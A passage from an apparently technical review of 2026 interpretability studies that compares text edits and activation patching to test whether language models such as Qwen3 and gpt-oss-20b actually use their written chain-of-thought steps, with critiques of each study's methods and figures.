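Another possible explanation is that nearly all the disagreement comes from a single step in each chain. This would fit the threefold drop in the gap, because the share of edits that fall on the last step also drops threefold, from one in two to one in six. The paper gives no results by step, but the last step is a good candidate because the model only has to copy it into the answer. To copy a name, the model may rely on the word itself, which the layers below the patch still hold. If so, the text edit gives the right result on these steps and the patch does not.

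This could be checked by leaving out the last steps and comparing the two methods again.

### The smaller model on longer chains

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret Qwen3-1.7B's fall from 68.4% to 29.7% as evidence that its steps become decorative on harder problems. If they were decorative, the model could follow six lookups without using its written results. That seems unlikely, because even with those results, fewer than half of its runs were correct and in the required format.

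The model may instead have made an error while following the altered chain. Its text-edit score was 9 to 19 points higher than its patch score at each length, so on six-step chains even a text edit produced the target less than half the time. Keeping only runs with correct answers doesn't solve this problem, because a model can solve the original chain and still fail on the altered one.

As with code traces, it would help to know how well the model does without written steps and how often it keeps its original answer after an edit. The study also covers only two small models from one family, so it can't show that dependence on written steps grows with model size.

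Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found the opposite order for the same two models. They replaced activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the answer. They then did the same at random positions outside the reasoning and calculated

index = (fall at reasoning − fall elsewhere) / (fall at reasoning + fall elsewhere)

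with negative values set to zero. If the falls are 3 and 1, the index is 0.5. Averaged over layers, it was 0.0555 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B.

An index of zero also results when patches elsewhere do as much damage, so it doesn't mean that the reasoning had no effect. The comparison used only 20 questions, and the reasoning was mainly facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset rather than written by the models. The results for two unrelated models are also identical in every column, which suggests a copying error. These results are too weak to overturn the order that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found, but they are a reason not to generalise from it.

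### Patching a chain into a direct answer

A known target is especially useful because almost any disturbance can sometimes produce a correct answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) took activations from single tokens of a chain of thought and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer the same school mathematics problem without showing its work. Before any insertion, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain of thought and 8.7% without one. At least one insertion gave the correct answer on 99.5% of problems, including nearly all those where the chain of thought had ended in a wrong answer.

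That figure counts a problem as solved if any of a very large number of patches works, since Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token at about half the layers. A typical patch succeeded much less often, in roughly 20% to 30% of cases for Llama. When they replaced the activations behind successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still led to the correct answer.

What the model wrote after the patch helps explain this. It was right 62.5% of the time when it began to write out full reasoning despite its instructions, and 10.8% of the time when it gave only an answer. Activations from verbs worked more often than those from numbers used in the calculations (41.8% against 13.2%). Some patches may therefore have triggered reasoning without containing a solution. The model could then work out the answer from the question, which was still in the prompt.

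The follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), found that a simple probe can predict from an activation whether its patch will succeed. Successful activations therefore share something, which could be part of a solution or a tendency to start reasoning. In the lookup test, answering the original question afresh would give Fasko, so an answer of Quandel is much better evidence that specific information passed through the patch.

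### The Brown objection

Text edits and patches both rely on the assumption that the model works the same way after the intervention as before it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), at Brown University, challenge this assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They tested gpt-oss-20b on sums of two three-digit numbers, using 256 chains in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the chain is "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546".

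If an experimenter changes the second 511 to 611, the next result should be 641. After edits of this kind, the model gave the implied number only 21.1% of the time. When Kang and colleagues instead patched the activations in layers 5 to 19, the model mostly gave the implied number. The text edit therefore showed less dependence than the patch here, whereas for lookups it showed more.

They suspected that the model detects the edit in its early layers and then draws on other parts of the text. To test this, they recorded which positions the model attends to in unedited problems and forced the same attention patterns on the edited ones. The rate rose to 73.3%. When they used attention patterns from other edited problems instead, the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the attention was not enough by itself to cause the rise.

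This is good evidence that the edit changed how the model used the text. In an ordinary run, the model may well calculate 541 from the written 511, and stop doing so only because someone has edited it. If so, a low score after a text edit understates the step's role. But forcing the attention is also an intervention, and it limits the model's ability to compare the two copies of 511. So neither the 73.3% nor the 21.1% directly measures what happens in ordinary runs.

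A simpler edit, changing both copies of the subtotal, avoids much of the problem. When Kang and colleagues did this, the model gave the implied result every time, even though "111 + 400 = 611" is false and the question was still there. So the model seems to have reacted to the disagreement between the copies more than to the false sum. The end of the chain, which states the total twice, showed the same pattern. Changing only the last copy never altered the answer, while changing both altered it in 99.2% of cases.

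Text edits may have worked so well in lookup chains because the written steps normally contain only one copy of each intermediate name. If Qwen3-4B had been detecting the edits in its early layers and avoiding them, patches at layer 8 should have outperformed text edits, as they did for gpt-oss-20b.

Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and reached a wrong answer by using it in 3.3%. In another 13.3%, it reasoned with the error but gave the correct sum anyway. In the remaining 10%, it made the error part of a new calculation. With 500 inserted into the working for 252 + 175, for instance, the model wrote "252 + 500 - 325", which gives the correct total of 427.

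After an edit, the model often gave substantial probability to both the original number and the implied one, so a small change could decide which was more probable. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the answer the model gives. In some of the 111 cases where the answer switched after a text edit but not after a patch, the two numbers may have been nearly tied both times.
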